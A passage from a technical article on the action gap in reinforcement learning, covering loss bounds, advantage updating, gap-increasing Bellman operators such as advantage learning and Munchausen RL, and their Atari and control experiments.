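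The analogy has also led to a training method. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) treats the choice of action as a classification problem and weights each mistake by the action gap. Training then focuses on the states where a wrong choice loses a lot of value, rather than on getting every state right.

### Removing the shared error

Farahmand's ε is the largest error in any Q-value, so it includes the error shared by all actions. Adding 100 to every Q-value of a perfect network leaves its policy perfect, but with c = 1 and ζ = 1 it raises the bound to 200² = 40,000 before multiplying by C.

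The loss depends only on the greedy actions, so before applying either bound we can subtract the same amount b(s) from every action's estimated value in state s, as we did for the half-gap rule. If b(s) is the midpoint between the highest and lowest errors in that state, the largest remaining error is half the spread, which is the difference between those two errors. Let w be the largest spread in any state. The classical bound becomes w/(1 − γ), and Farahmand's becomes C·c·w^(1+ζ).

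This is an elementary extension of the two theorems and not something that Singh and Yee or Farahmand prove. It makes a large difference for the three hypothetical networks from the first section, which estimated true values of 10.0, 9.8 and 7.0:

| | Largest error | Largest possible shortfall, from that error | Spread of the errors | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A (100 too high) | 100 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
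| Network B (small, opposite errors) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| Network C (values divided by ten) | 9.00 | 18.00 | 2.70 | 0 |

The shortfall in a single state can't exceed the spread. By this measure, A is harmless and B may be a problem. The spread still overstates the risk for C, because C's errors come from a change of scale, which subtraction can't undo.

We could go further and allow any change to the values that keeps the greedy action the same. The smallest remaining error would then be half the actual shortfall, so doubling it would give an exact bound. But that bound would be useless, because we would have to know the shortfall to calculate it. Subtracting b(s) is a more limited change that still removes the part of the error that can grow without limit.

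Qian and Murphy (2011), in *Performance guarantees for individualized treatment rules*, had already proved a bound of this kind for single decisions with any finite number of actions. They wanted to choose the best treatment for each patient using the results of a randomised trial. They subtract the average predicted response over all treatments from each prediction to isolate the differences between treatments, then bound the loss by a power of the mean squared error in those differences. Under a margin condition with exponent 1, this power is 2/3, which is equivalent to a power of 4/3 for the root-mean-square error, the same exponent as in Farahmand's theorem.

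They also give an example in which a better fit produces a worse policy. A patient's characteristic x is uniform between −1 and 1. One treatment has an average response of (x − 1/3)² and the other has minus that amount, so the first is always at least as good. A program fits straight lines to these curves by least squares. The fitted line for the first treatment is 4/9 − 2x/3, which is negative above x = 2/3, so the program gives the wrong treatment to one patient in six. The average response falls from 36/81 to 29/81. A horizontal line at any height above zero would have given every patient the right treatment, but least squares does not select such a line because it fits the data less well.

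Shi, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons*, extended the approach to agents that make many decisions in sequence. Their method starts from the Q-values of an existing algorithm such as DQN, then estimates how much better or worse each action is than a fixed baseline action. Under a margin condition, the rate at which the policy improves depends on the error in these differences. (They call the method advantage learning, which is also the name of an unrelated rule that widens the learned gaps.)

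The differences between action values can be easier to learn than the values themselves. Suppose the reward is the sum of a part that varies irregularly with the state but is the same for all actions, and a smooth part that depends on the action. If the next state doesn't depend on the action or the current state, the irregular part cancels in the difference, leaving a smooth function. In general, the best achievable error for a function of d variables with smoothness p shrinks as n^(−p/(2p+d)), where n is the number of observations. With four variables and 10,000 observations, raising the smoothness from 1 to 2 reduces this factor from about 0.22 to 0.10.

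Shi and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, including Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. They used 200 recorded episodes and ran each comparison ten times. In most cases, their policies scored higher than the DQN, Double DQN and quantile DQN policies they started from. They caution that the correction can increase the variance of the estimates when data are scarce, so the faster theoretical rate doesn't guarantee a better policy from a small dataset.

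### How fast the loss falls with more data

Farahmand left problems with more than two actions for later work. Hu and colleagues covered any finite number of actions in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps. The argument is nearly the same, because the shortfall from any wrong choice is at least the gap and at most 2ε, so a mistake still requires a gap of at most 2ε.

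They also avoid Farahmand's concentrability coefficient. Their gap condition must hold for the states visited by every policy the learner might produce, not only the optimal one. This is a stronger assumption about the gaps, but it covers the states where the agent makes its mistakes. If the error in the Q-values shrinks at a certain rate as data accumulate, the loss shrinks at that rate raised to the power 1 + ζ.

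When the states are continuous, we should usually expect ζ = 1, because the best action tends to change at a boundary where the values of two actions cross. Close to the boundary, the gap grows in proportion to the distance from it, so the share of states with a gap below t is roughly proportional to t. Hu and colleagues prove that ζ = 1 when Q* is linear in known features of the state and the visited states aren't too concentrated in one region. For other smooth problems, they offer it as a heuristic.

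With linear features and data that cover them well, the error in the Q-values falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded steps. With ζ = 1, the loss falls as 1/n, so four times as much data halves the error and divides the loss by four. Older analyses predicted that the loss would fall only as fast as the error.

Hu and colleagues checked this prediction in a simulation with two actions, a two-dimensional state and a discount factor of 0.9. They used 64 to 512 recorded steps and ran 70 repetitions at each size. The loss fell roughly as n^(−0.96), with a 75 per cent confidence interval of ±0.08 on the exponent. This is consistent with 1/n and rules out 1/√n in this problem. However, the linear model was correct by construction, which may not be true of a neural network playing Atari.

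A problem with finitely many states has a smallest non-zero gap. If all errors are below half that gap, the agent chooses a best action in every state. The chance of a larger error falls exponentially with the amount of data, so the expected loss does too. But the guarantee starts only after a minimum number of recorded steps, which grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap. With γ = 0.99 and a smallest gap of 0.04, the formula requires more than 500 billion steps even if every other factor in it equals 1. Real learners may need far fewer, since the constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, but the theorem can't explain good play after a few million steps.

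### When the actions are continuous

A robot that can turn a wheel by any angle has no action gap. If the best angle is 10 degrees, 10.001 degrees is almost as good, and there is always another angle even closer to 10. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2026) replaces the gap with the shape of the value function around its peak.

Suppose the true value of action a is 10 − a², so the best action is 0. An estimate with an error of λa peaks at a = λ/2, where the true value is λ²/4 lower than at the best action. With λ = 0.1, the loss is only 0.0025. An error of the same size that jumps up and down between neighbouring actions can do much more harm. If it lies between −0.1 and 0.1, it can move the peak to an action that is 0.2 worse. A constant error of 100 does not change which action is chosen, just as when there are only a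 few actions.

Wang, Blanchet and Glynn derive how fast the loss falls, assuming that the error in the Q-values falls as 1/√n. The loss falls as 1/n if the peaks are quadratic, very flat peaks are rare enough, and the error varies smoothly across actions. Without that smoothness, the loss is only guaranteed to fall as 1/√n. They also prove that no method can improve on these rates in general, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. In examples from inventory control and service allocation, they show that the errors have the required smoothness under mild conditions.

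### Estimates that are still changing

These theorems concern an estimate of Q* that the agent already has. The Atari experiments compared the learned values with the returns of the agent's own policy, which may be far below the optimal returns. A network can predict its own poor results perfectly and still be far from Q*, so measured overestimation isn't a direct substitute for ε. Nobody knows Q* or the distribution of its gaps for these games either. The theorems explain how an agent can play well with inaccurate values, but they don't predict how well a particular DQN agent will play.

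Kolomeytsev uses the gap in the current learned values, which is closer to the situation during training. In the deep V-learning setting, the network estimates only state values, and the agent compares actions with a predictive model. Like DQN, the method uses a target network. If the model is exact and the current and target networks differ by at most δ in any state value, their greedy actions can differ only where the learned gap is at most 2γδ. Errors of up to ε in the action values can narrow a gap by at most 2ε, so a condition on the gaps in Q* carries over to the learned gaps if the learned values are close enough to Q*.

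Kolomeytsev also constructs a case in which more training doesn't help. In a problem with three steps and two actions, the agent's model misjudges two rewards by η in opposite directions, and the rest of the learning process is perfect. The loss can stay arbitrarily close to 2γη however long training continues. Further updates would correct the error in the waiting example because it was in the learned values, but this error is in the model that ranks the actions, which training the values doesn't change.

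A small gap can also make it harder to learn from data. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) concludes that learning can be impossible when a dataset covers only some of the relevant states and actions, especially if the gap is tiny or zero. It also concludes that some assumption about the gap or a unique best action is unavoidable in that setting. Farahmand's theorem doesn't address this difficulty, because it takes the estimate of Q* as given and concerns only the loss from acting on it.

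## Learning rules that widen the action gap

An agent that acts many times a second has narrow action gaps, because no single action lasts long enough to matter much. Baird's *Advantage Updating* (1993) identified this as a weakness of Q-learning and proposed a learning rule to avoid it. Later rules widen the learned gap by lowering the values of the worse actions.

### Why short time steps narrow the gap

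When an agent takes one wrong action and then acts optimally, all the loss comes from a single time step. Halving the length of the step roughly halves the loss but hardly changes the value of the state, which covers all future reward.

The effect is easy to calculate in Baird's test problem. A controller sets the speed of a point on a line, and it loses reward at a rate equal to the square of the point's position plus the square of its speed. Without discounting, the best policy is to move towards zero at a speed equal to the remaining distance. From position 1, this policy loses 1 in total. Suppose the controller instead leaves the point where it is for one time step before following the best policy. It loses reward at a rate of 1 during that step, and then loses a further 1 by following the best policy.

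| Length of the step | Value of moving at the best speed | Value of standing still | Difference | Difference divided by the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | −1.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −1 | −1.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.001 | −1 | −1.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

The figures leave out a tiny correction that arises because the controller has to hold its speed constant during each step. With a step of 0.001, a network must estimate both values to within 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent, to guarantee the correct ranking.

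Small shortfalls still add up, as they did for the agent that waited forever. If the controller always stands still at position 1, the shortfalls total 1 per unit of time whether the steps are long or short. So when gaps are narrow because the agent acts often, we can't assume that choosing the wrong action is harmless.

Baird's remedy, advantage updating, divides the separately stored advantages by the length of the step, h:

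A(s,a) = [Q(s,a) − V(s)] / h

The rescaled advantage of standing still is −1 in every row of the table. The algorithm learns this advantage by adding the reward from a step to the resulting change in state value (with discounting) and dividing the total by h. A second update keeps the best advantage in each state at zero.

Baird trained 100 copies of each method until the average error in their policies fell below 0.001. When the step length was cut from 0.1 to 0.0001, the number of time steps needed rose from 239 to 96,764 for Q-learning, but only from 214 to 216 for advantage updating. Noise in the rewards also slowed Q-learning more than advantage updating, by a factor of up to seven. In *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, Harmon, Baird and Klopf again found that advantage updating converged at every step length, while Q-learning failed to converge as the steps became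 short.

Baird's functions could represent the correct Q-values exactly, so limited flexibility doesn't explain why Q-learning was slow. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the action gap, because advantage updating also divides its corrections to the state value by h and so learns state values faster too.

### Deep networks with short time steps

*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) proved a general version of Baird's argument. If a system changes smoothly over time, the difference between Q(s,a) and V(s) shrinks at least in proportion to the time step. In continuous time, every action in a state has the same Q-value, so Q-values cannot rank the actions.

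The proof requires the state value to change smoothly from one state to the next, but the value doesn't always do so. A pendulum moving slightly too slowly to reach the top needs another swing, so the state value drops abruptly just below the speed required. Near such a drop, even a very short action can make a large difference to the value.

Their method, Deep Advantage Updating, uses one network for the state value and another for the advantages, and combines them as

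Q(s,a) = V(s) + h · [Ā(s,a) − max Ā(s,a′)]

where Ā is the raw output of the advantage network. Subtracting the maximum makes the best action's advantage zero. The learning rates are also proportional to h. The dueling network of Wang, Schaul and colleagues has similar branches but no factor h, so its advantage branch has to output smaller and smaller numbers as the steps get shorter.

Short time steps also undermine epsilon-greedy exploration. A car that steers left or right at random a thousand times a second goes nearly straight, because the random actions average out. Tallec and colleagues instead added slowly changing random noise to each action's advantage, so the agent keeps trying the same action for a while.

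They tested Deep Advantage Updating on five simulated control tasks, averaging five runs at each of several step lengths. They adjusted the discount factor to the step length for all methods, since otherwise an agent with shorter steps would look less far ahead in time. On the four tasks with continuous actions, they compared it with DDPG, a relative of DQN in which a second network learns to choose the action with the highest Q-value. Deep Advantage Updating performed reasonably at every step length on Pendulum, Bipedal Walker and Ant. With shorter steps, DDPG got worse on Ant and Half-Cheetah and became more erratic on Pendulum.

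The results were less clear on the other tasks. Deep Advantage Updating was itself sensitive to the step length on Half-Cheetah. Cartpole was the only task with discrete actions, and so the only comparison with DQN, but its results were too noisy to interpret. The experiments therefore provide better evidence about DDPG than about agents like DQN, which plays Atari games.

### Rescaling the gap also rescales the noise

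Dividing the advantages by a small time step also magnifies any randomness in the returns. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in agents that learn the distribution of returns instead of just the average.

In one example, an agent can either stay where it is or move along a line at an average speed of 10, with random jitter. It earns reward at a rate equal to its position, and the episode lasts 10 units of time. Suppose it starts at zero, moves for one time step of length h and then stays put. The move adds about 10h to its position, and so about 100h to its return. The jitter shifts its position by a random amount of typical size √h, which changes the return by about 10√h.

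With h = 0.01, the average gain and the typical random variation are both 1. With h = 0.0001, the gain is 0.01 and the variation is 0.1. Dividing by h raises the gain to 100 and the variation to 1,000. The gap is now wide, but the variation is still ten times the gain, so a single observed return is no better a guide to the right action than it was before the division.

Wiltzer and colleagues show that, in a broad class of problems, the gap in average return shrinks in proportion to the time step h, while the distance between the return distributions shrinks only in proportion to √h. An algorithm can therefore keep either the gap in averages or the random variation at a steady size as the steps get shorter, but not both.

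Their own method divides by √h, which keeps the variation steady and lets the gaps between the averages shrink. They tested it on simulated option trading, using price models based on ten stocks, with ten runs for each. It outperformed every competitor at all but the two lowest decision frequencies, where it came close to the best. The three methods that kept the average advantages at a steady size, including Deep Advantage Updating, were less reliable and performed almost identically. In this experiment, the method with the widest gaps in average return did not perform best.

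Some rescaling was still useful. At 35 decisions a second, one of the two actions available at the start ended the episode immediately with a return of zero, the lowest possible. The √h method learned that this action was worse, while an ordinary distributional version of DQN had difficulty telling the two apart.

### Eating cake once or every time

Bellemare and colleagues instead changed the Bellman operator. They started from an oddity in Q*. Its value for a worse action assumes that the agent takes the action once and then acts optimally, even if it returns to the same state at the next step. But an agent that mistakenly ranks that action first will take it every time it is in that state, so it may do much worse than Q* implies.

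Their example has two states. In the first, the agent can eat cake for a reward of 1 or abstain for a reward of 0. If it abstains, it stays in the same state. If it eats, there is a 50 per cent chance that it ends up permanently in a bad state worth −2(1 + ε)/γ, where ε is a small positive number. Suppose ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The bad state is then worth about −2.44. An agent that always abstains gets 0, which is the best it can do. Eating once and then abstaining is worth

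1 + 0.9 × (½ × 0 + ½ × (−2.44)) = −0.1

The gap in Q* is therefore 0.1. But an agent that eats at every opportunity has a 50 per cent chance of being in the same position again, so its value q satisfies q = −0.1 + 0.45q, which gives q ≈ −0.18.

The consistent Bellman operator assigns this lower value to eating. If an action leads to a different state, the operator uses the highest value there, as usual. If the agent remains in the same state, the operator uses the value of the same action again:

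T_C Q(s,a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) ] if s′ ≠ s, and E[ r + γ Q(s,a) ] if s′ = s

When both outcomes are possible, it averages them, weighted by probability. Applying it repeatedly from zero gives eating the values −0.1, −0.145, −0.165 and so on, approaching −0.18, while abstaining stays at 0. The gap grows from 0.1 to about 0.18, so by the half-gap rule the agent can tolerate errors of up to about 0.09 instead of 0.05.

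In general, the operator multiplies an action's shortfall by 1/(1 − γp), where p is the probability that the action leaves the agent in the same state. In the cake example the multiplier is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If the action always leads to a different state, p is zero and the shortfall stays the same, even if the agent returns two steps later.

Few tasks return an agent to exactly the same state, but many programs group similar states, for instance into grid cells. With short time steps, the agent usually remains in the same cell after an action. If both p and γ are 0.99, the multiplier is about 50. The operator therefore widens gaps most where short time steps would otherwise make them very narrow.

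### Advantage learning and its limit

A neural network has no grid cells, so p has no obvious meaning there. Advantage learning, which Baird introduced in 1999, replaces γp with a constant α between 0 and 1. Bellemare and colleagues write its operator as

T_AL Q(s,a) = TQ(s,a) − α[V(s) − Q(s,a)]

where T is the ordinary Bellman operator. The term in brackets is the action's current shortfall from the highest Q-value in the state. It is zero for the greedy action, which therefore gets the ordinary update. The update for every other action is lower by a fraction α of its shortfall.

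To find the limit, suppose that the highest value in every state has reached V*. The ordinary operator then gives Q*(s,a), since it uses only the highest value in the next state. In the limit, the learned value must satisfy

Q(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − α[V*(s) − Q(s,a)]

Solving for Q(s,a) gives

Q(s,a) = V*(s) − [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)] / (1 − α)

If an action is optimal, the term in brackets is zero and the action's value is V*(s), just as in ordinary Q-learning. For any other action, the rule divides the shortfall from V*(s) by 1 − α. With α = 0.9, every shortfall becomes ten times as large.

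Take the earlier state with three actions worth 10.0, 9.8 and 7.0. With α = 0.9, their values become 10, 8 and −20. The gap grows from 0.2 to 2, and the error that the half-gap rule allows grows from 0.1 to 1. However, only the first value is still the expected return Q*. Taking the third action and then acting optimally would still earn 7, although its learned value is −20. The value could be negative even in a game with no negative rewards. (The new values are correct for a different reward function, which penalises the worse actions.)

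The penalties build up gradually. If the highest values have already settled at V* and an action with a true shortfall of 1 starts at its correct value, its learned shortfall grows to 1.9, 2.71 and 3.44 over the first three updates. Each new shortfall is 1 plus 0.9 times the previous one, so the sequence approaches 10.

In Baird's original version, 1 − α is proportional to the length of the time step. The shorter the step, the more the rule magnifies the shortfalls, which offsets the narrowing of the gap. The original also divides the whole update by 1 − α. Bellemare and colleagues believed this division made the rule less stable, so they rearranged the rule to avoid it. Both versions have the same limit.

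To use the rule in DQN, they subtracted the penalty from the usual target. For a recorded step, the target becomes

y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′; θ⁻) − α[ max Q(s,a′; θ⁻) − Q(s,a; θ⁻) ]

The target network supplies all three values. Agents did worse when the current network supplied the penalty instead.

### What the theorem guarantees

The penalty depends on the current estimates, which may be wrong. If the network underrates the best action, advantage learning lowers the update for that action and not for the one that the network wrongly prefers. Bellemare and colleagues proved that this can't continue forever if the algorithm stores the values exactly. Their theorem covers any operator T′ that meets two conditions for some α of at least 0 and less than 1, whatever the current Q-values are:

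1. T′Q(s,a) ≤ TQ(s,a)
2. T′Q(s,a) ≥ TQ(s,a) − α[V(s) − Q(s,a)]

The first condition prevents the new operator from giving a higher value than the ordinary Bellman operator, and the second limits how far it can lower a value. Advantage learning applies the largest reduction allowed, and the ordinary Bellman operator applies none.

Any such operator is optimality-preserving. Applied repeatedly from any starting values, it makes the highest value in every state converge to V*(s), while every action that is worse under Q* stays below V*(s) in the limit. The operator is also gap-increasing, meaning each action ends up at least as far below the best one as it is under Q*. The ordinary operator also meets this definition because it leaves the gaps equal to those under Q*. An operator is strictly gap-increasing if it widens the gap for at least one action in one state.

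The proof first shows that the highest values settle. Call their limit W(s). By the first condition, W(s) can't exceed the best result of an ordinary Bellman update. To see that it can't fall below that result either, suppose an action's value settles at q and its ordinary update at u. The second condition gives

q ≥ u − α[W(s) − q], and so q ≥ [u − αW(s)] / (1 − α)

Since q can't be higher than W(s), u can't be either. W therefore satisfies the Bellman equation, and the only solution is V*. (The full proof also allows for the values of worse actions that never settle.)

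The guarantee applies to the limit, and an agent may choose worse actions for longer before reaching it. Suppose a state has two actions that end the episode, with true values of 1 and 0.9 but initial estimates of 0 and 5. One ordinary Bellman update corrects both estimates. The first advantage learning update with α = 0.9 lowers the better action's value to 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 and sets the worse action's to its true value of 0.9. The better action's value then rises slowly and doesn't exceed the other's until the 18th update. After that, it settles at 1 while the worse action's value falls towards 0, so the gap approaches 1, ten times the true gap of 0.1.

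The conditions are close to the weakest possible. Bellemare and colleagues show that the highest value can fail to reach V*, even in a problem with one state, if an operator raises values above the ordinary update or lowers them by more than the full shortfall. They leave open what happens in general when α = 1.

The theorem also assumes that the algorithm can store a separate, exact value for every action in every state, because the proof depends on how each value changes from one application of the operator to the next. In a neural network, lowering the value of one action also changes the values of other actions and states, so the best action may not keep the value V*. The usual argument for convergence doesn't help here, because advantage learning, unlike the consistent operator, doesn't necessarily reduce the largest error by a factor of γ at each step.

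### Persistent and lazy rules

The conditions leave room for quite different rules. Persistent advantage learning encourages an agent to continue with the same action, which can be useful when it makes many decisions per second. Its operator is

T_PAL Q(s,a) = max{ T_AL Q(s,a), E[ r + γQ(s′,a) ] }

The second expression is the value of taking action a now and repeating it at the next step. If a will be the best action in the next state, this value equals the ordinary Bellman update, so the rule applies no penalty. In the three-action example, the second action would keep its value of 9.8 instead of falling to 8 if it were certain to be best at the next step. If the action would be a poor choice in the next state too, the rule applies the smaller of two penalties, one based on the current state and the other on the next.

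The "lazy" operator often leaves a value unchanged. It ignores the ordinary Bellman update if this would raise the action's value, or leave it the same, without bringing it close to the highest value in the state. Specifically, it keeps the old value when

Q(s,a) ≤ TQ(s,a) ≤ αV(s) + (1 − α)Q(s,a)

and uses the ordinary update otherwise. Bellemare and colleagues describe the rule as updating values only when this would affect the greedy policy, although it also applies every decrease.

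Suppose the best action is worth 10, another is worth 5, and α = 0.9. If the estimate for the second action is 3, the ordinary update would raise it to 5. That is below the threshold of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3, so the lazy operator leaves the estimate at 3. Once the best action's value has settled at 10, any estimate for the second action from −40 to 5 stays unchanged. The upper end is the true value, and the lower end is the value advantage learning converges to. Two agents could therefore settle on very different values for the same action and still choose optimally. Their learned values can be used to rank the second action below the best one, but not to measure how much worse it is.

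Bellemare and colleagues present the lazy operator as a curiosity and report no experiments with it.

### A bicycle and 60 Atari games

The first experiment used a simulated bicycle. The agent had to balance it and ride to a goal one kilometre away, making a decision every hundredth of a second. A successful ride usually took at least 50,000 steps. The program stored Q-values at a million grid points, ten along each of six dimensions, and averaged the values at nearby points to estimate those in between. A single step typically changed the bicycle's angle to the goal by less than 1/200 of a grid cell's width.

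Bellemare and colleagues computed the values by value iteration, so the comparison did not depend on how an agent explored. They used a version of the consistent operator suited to this kind of averaging. At each grid point it takes the lower of the ordinary and modified updates, so the first condition holds. Its policies balanced and reached the goal after fewer iterations than those from the ordinary operator, whose early policies circled the goal indefinitely. With only eight grid points per dimension, the consistent operator still produced policies that reached the goal, but the ordinary operator never did. Advantage learning and its persistent version also did better than the ordinary operator, though they seemed slightly less stable on the coarser grid.

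For the Atari tests, Bellemare and colleagues changed only DQN's learning rule and compared the results on 60 games. They chose α by hand, based on scores in five of the games. The main test used 100 million frames of training and ten trials per game. In a quarter of the frames, the emulator repeated the previous action instead of accepting the new one, to make the controls less predictable.

Advantage learning scored significantly better than DQN in 37 games and significantly worse in one, Atlantis. Persistent advantage learning was significantly better than DQN in 35 games and significantly worse in one, James Bond. These comparisons used a 99 per cent confidence level for each game. For each rule, more than 20 games showed no significant difference from DQN. Persistent advantage learning did better than plain advantage learning in 16 games and worse in six.

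They also trained the agents under the original DQN conditions, with 200 million frames, no random repetition of actions and three trials. The median improvement over DQN was 8.4 per cent for advantage learning and 9.1 per cent for the persistent version. The mean improvements were 27.0 and 32.5 per cent, so a minority of games with large gains raised the averages. These are some of the highest scores that each method reached:

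| Game | DQN | Advantage learning | Persistent advantage learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix (used to choose α) | 6,075 | 12,852 | 19,565 |
| Seaquest (used to choose α) | 5,458 | 8,671 | 13,231 |
| Wizard of Wor | 2,410 | 9,541 | 10,254 |
| Demon Attack | 23,212 | 27,153 | 70,908 |
| Atlantis | 636,658 | 553,592 | 1,465,250 |
| Private Eye | 958 | 5,276 | 339 |
| Chopper Command | 8,196 | 5,431 | 5,735 |
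| Venture | 374 | 199 | 244 |

The significance tests are better evidence than the percentages because they use ten trials per game, while the percentages use three. Bellemare and colleagues describe the learning curves they plot, for Asterix and Space Invaders, as representative, but both games were among the five they used to choose α. Most of the gains can't be due to this choice, because those five games make up only a small part of the 37 and 35 wins.

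Bellemare and colleagues checked whether the rules had widened the gaps by recording one episode of Space Invaders played by a trained DQN agent and computing the values that each of the three trained networks assigned to the same states. Both new rules produced much wider gaps than DQN. They also produced lower state values, so the wider gaps were not a side effect of larger values overall. Bellemare and colleagues consider these lower values more realistic.

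The theorem predicts wider gaps but not lower state values, since the best action's value should approach V* under all three rules. Bellemare and colleagues hypothesise that the wider gaps reduced the maximisation bias, which is strongest when the values in a state are close together. One episode of one game is not enough to test this.

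## Whether wider gaps explain the better scores

A wider learned gap can explain a better score only if the gap grows by more than the errors that could reverse it. *A General Family of Robust Stochastic Operators for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes randomized versions of the gap-increasing rules and says they outperform the fixed versions "due to a larger action gap". But gap-increasing rules also average out errors, lower the value estimates and change the speed of learning, any of which could raise the score.

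### Gap and noise under advantage learning

Take two actions in one state, and suppose the values of the next states are correct and stay fixed. Advantage learning lowers each action's update by a fraction α of its shortfall from the highest value in the state. When we subtract one action's update from the other's, that highest value cancels. Let D be the learned difference between the better and the worse action, g the true difference, and n the difference between the errors in the latest updates. Then

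new D = g + α · old D + n

Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022), in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning*, use an equivalent recursion without the errors in one of their proofs. Written out over many updates, it becomes

D = (g + n₀) + α(g + n₁) + α²(g + n₂) + …

where n₀ is the latest error, n₁ the one before it, and so on. As before, the true difference grows to g/(1 − α). An error that is the same at every update grows by the same factor. This happens, for example, when a network can't distinguish two situations that call for different actions. Independent errors that average zero partly cancel. Their variances add up instead, so if each has typical size σ, their sum has typical size σ/√(1 − α²).

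| α | Gap and persistent errors grow by | Independent errors grow by | Gap-to-noise ratio improves by | Updates until an initial error shrinks to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.15 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 230 |

Suppose two actions are worth 10.0 and 9.8, and every update adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each value. Ordinary Bellman updates then rank the actions wrongly 24 per cent of the time, while advantage learning with α = 0.9 does so about 0.1 per cent of the time. Advantage learning also reduces the maximisation bias from 0.04 to less than 0.001, which fits the hypothesis of Bellemare and colleagues that wider gaps lower the bias.

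However, the ranking is corrected here by averaging, not by the wider gap. Multiplying D by 1 − α doesn't affect the ranking, and it gives a weighted average of the noisy differences g + n, in which recent updates count most. An agent that averaged its updates this way without widening the gap would therefore always make the same choice as one that widened it. At α = 0.9, the average is as accurate as a plain average of 19 independent updates.

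A wider gap does help by itself against errors that don't enter later updates. In the DQN version of advantage learning, the target network supplies the penalty, so a brief change in the current network can alter the agent's next action without altering the targets. If the gap is ten times as wide, a change must be ten times as large to alter the action, so fewer changes will do so if they stay the same size. This may be why Schaul and colleagues found less policy churn under advantage learning. But the changes may also grow, because the network has to fit values that lie further apart.

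The benefit is probably smaller in practice than in the model, because DQN changes its weights only slightly at each update and so already averages over many samples, and because the next-state values also change in a real game.

### The cost in speed

The last column of the table shows the disadvantage of a long average, which is that the agent takes longer to forget its early mistakes. Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya (2019), in *Theoretical Analysis of Efficiency and Robustness of Softmax and Gap-Increasing Operators*, analysed a method with two settings, called conservative value iteration. The first is α, as in advantage learning. The second is a temperature τ, which replaces the highest value in a state with a smooth average:

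τ ln[ average of exp(Q(s,a)/τ) ]

For actions worth 10.0, 9.8 and 7.0, this gives 9.53 at τ = 1 and 9.97 at τ = 0.03. As τ approaches zero, the result approaches the maximum and the method becomes advantage learning. Zhang and colleagues describe the two settings as a way to trade error tolerance against speed of convergence. Kozuno and colleagues conclude that their results support using gap-increasing operators and show limitations of updates that use the plain maximum.

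By the calculation above, the best α depends on whether the errors are independent or persistent. A higher α makes the agent wait longer, which may be worthwhile if the errors are independent noise, but it doesn't make the ranking more reliable if they persist.

### Munchausen reinforcement learning

Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2020), in *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at a closely related rule by adding to the reward the logarithm of the action's probability under the agent's current policy. Under an optimal policy, this term would be zero for the best action and minus infinity for the others, which would make the best action obvious. The method uses the current policy because the agent doesn't know an optimal one.

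The method needs a policy that gives every action some probability, so it makes π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ). The reward r then becomes

r + ατ ln π(a|s)

The target also includes a small bonus for randomness in the choice of action at the next state. For the actions worth 10.0, 9.8 and 7.0, with τ = 0.03, the values of τ ln π are almost exactly the advantages, which are 0, −0.2 and −3.0. The new term is therefore a smooth version of the penalty in advantage learning.

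The difference in τ ln π between two actions equals the difference between their Q-values. The recursion for D is therefore the same as before, and the gap again grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α), though the true gap here is that of a slightly different problem, which also rewards randomness. Vieillard and colleagues' theorem gives the factor as (1 + α)/(1 − α), which would be 19 at α = 0.9. But solving their update equation gives 1/(1 − α), or 10, the same factor as for advantage learning.

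In their experiments, Vieillard and colleagues set α to 0.9 and did not let τ ln π fall below −1, since the penalty could otherwise become extremely large. With this cap, an action's learned shortfall can exceed its true shortfall by at most 0.9, so only true shortfalls of up to 0.1 grow the full tenfold. The three actions would end up at about 10, 8.9 and 6.1, instead of the 10, 8 and −20 that advantage learning gives.

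Their main theoretical result concerns errors, not the gap. With α = 1, each new policy maximises its expected value minus a penalty for differing from the previous policy. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022) explains that such a policy depends on an average of all past action values, which cancels errors under mild assumptions. After k updates, the loss is at most

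2/(1 − γ) · ‖(ε₁ + … + ε_k)/k‖ + 4/(1 − γ)² · (r_max + τ ln|A|)/k

Here ε₁ to ε_k are the errors in the updates, the double bars stand for the largest absolute value over all states and actions, r_max is the largest reward and |A| is the number of actions. Errors of +0.1 and −0.1 cancel in the first term. In the corresponding bound for ordinary value iteration, their absolute values add up, and the factor in front grows with 1/(1 − γ)² instead of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000 and 1/(1 − γ) is 100.

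The second term measures how much speed is lost. With rewards of at most 1, 18 actions and τ = 0.03, it comes to about 43,000/k, where k counts the refreshes of the target network. With Nagarajan and colleagues' training settings for DQN, an Atari run has about 5,000 refreshes. The term would still be almost 9 at the end of the run, more than half the average value of 15 in Seaquest. The bound therefore shows how averaging can help, but it can't explain particular Atari scores.

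Vieillard and colleagues tested the method on 60 Atari games over 200 million frames. Munchausen-DQN achieved higher mean and median scores, relative to human play, than both DQN and C51, an agent that learns the distribution of returns. They believed it was the first agent to beat a distributional agent without learning a distribution itself. They also added the log-policy term to IQN, another distributional agent, and the modified agent outperformed Rainbow, which in 2020 was considered the best agent that didn't rely on massively distributed computing.

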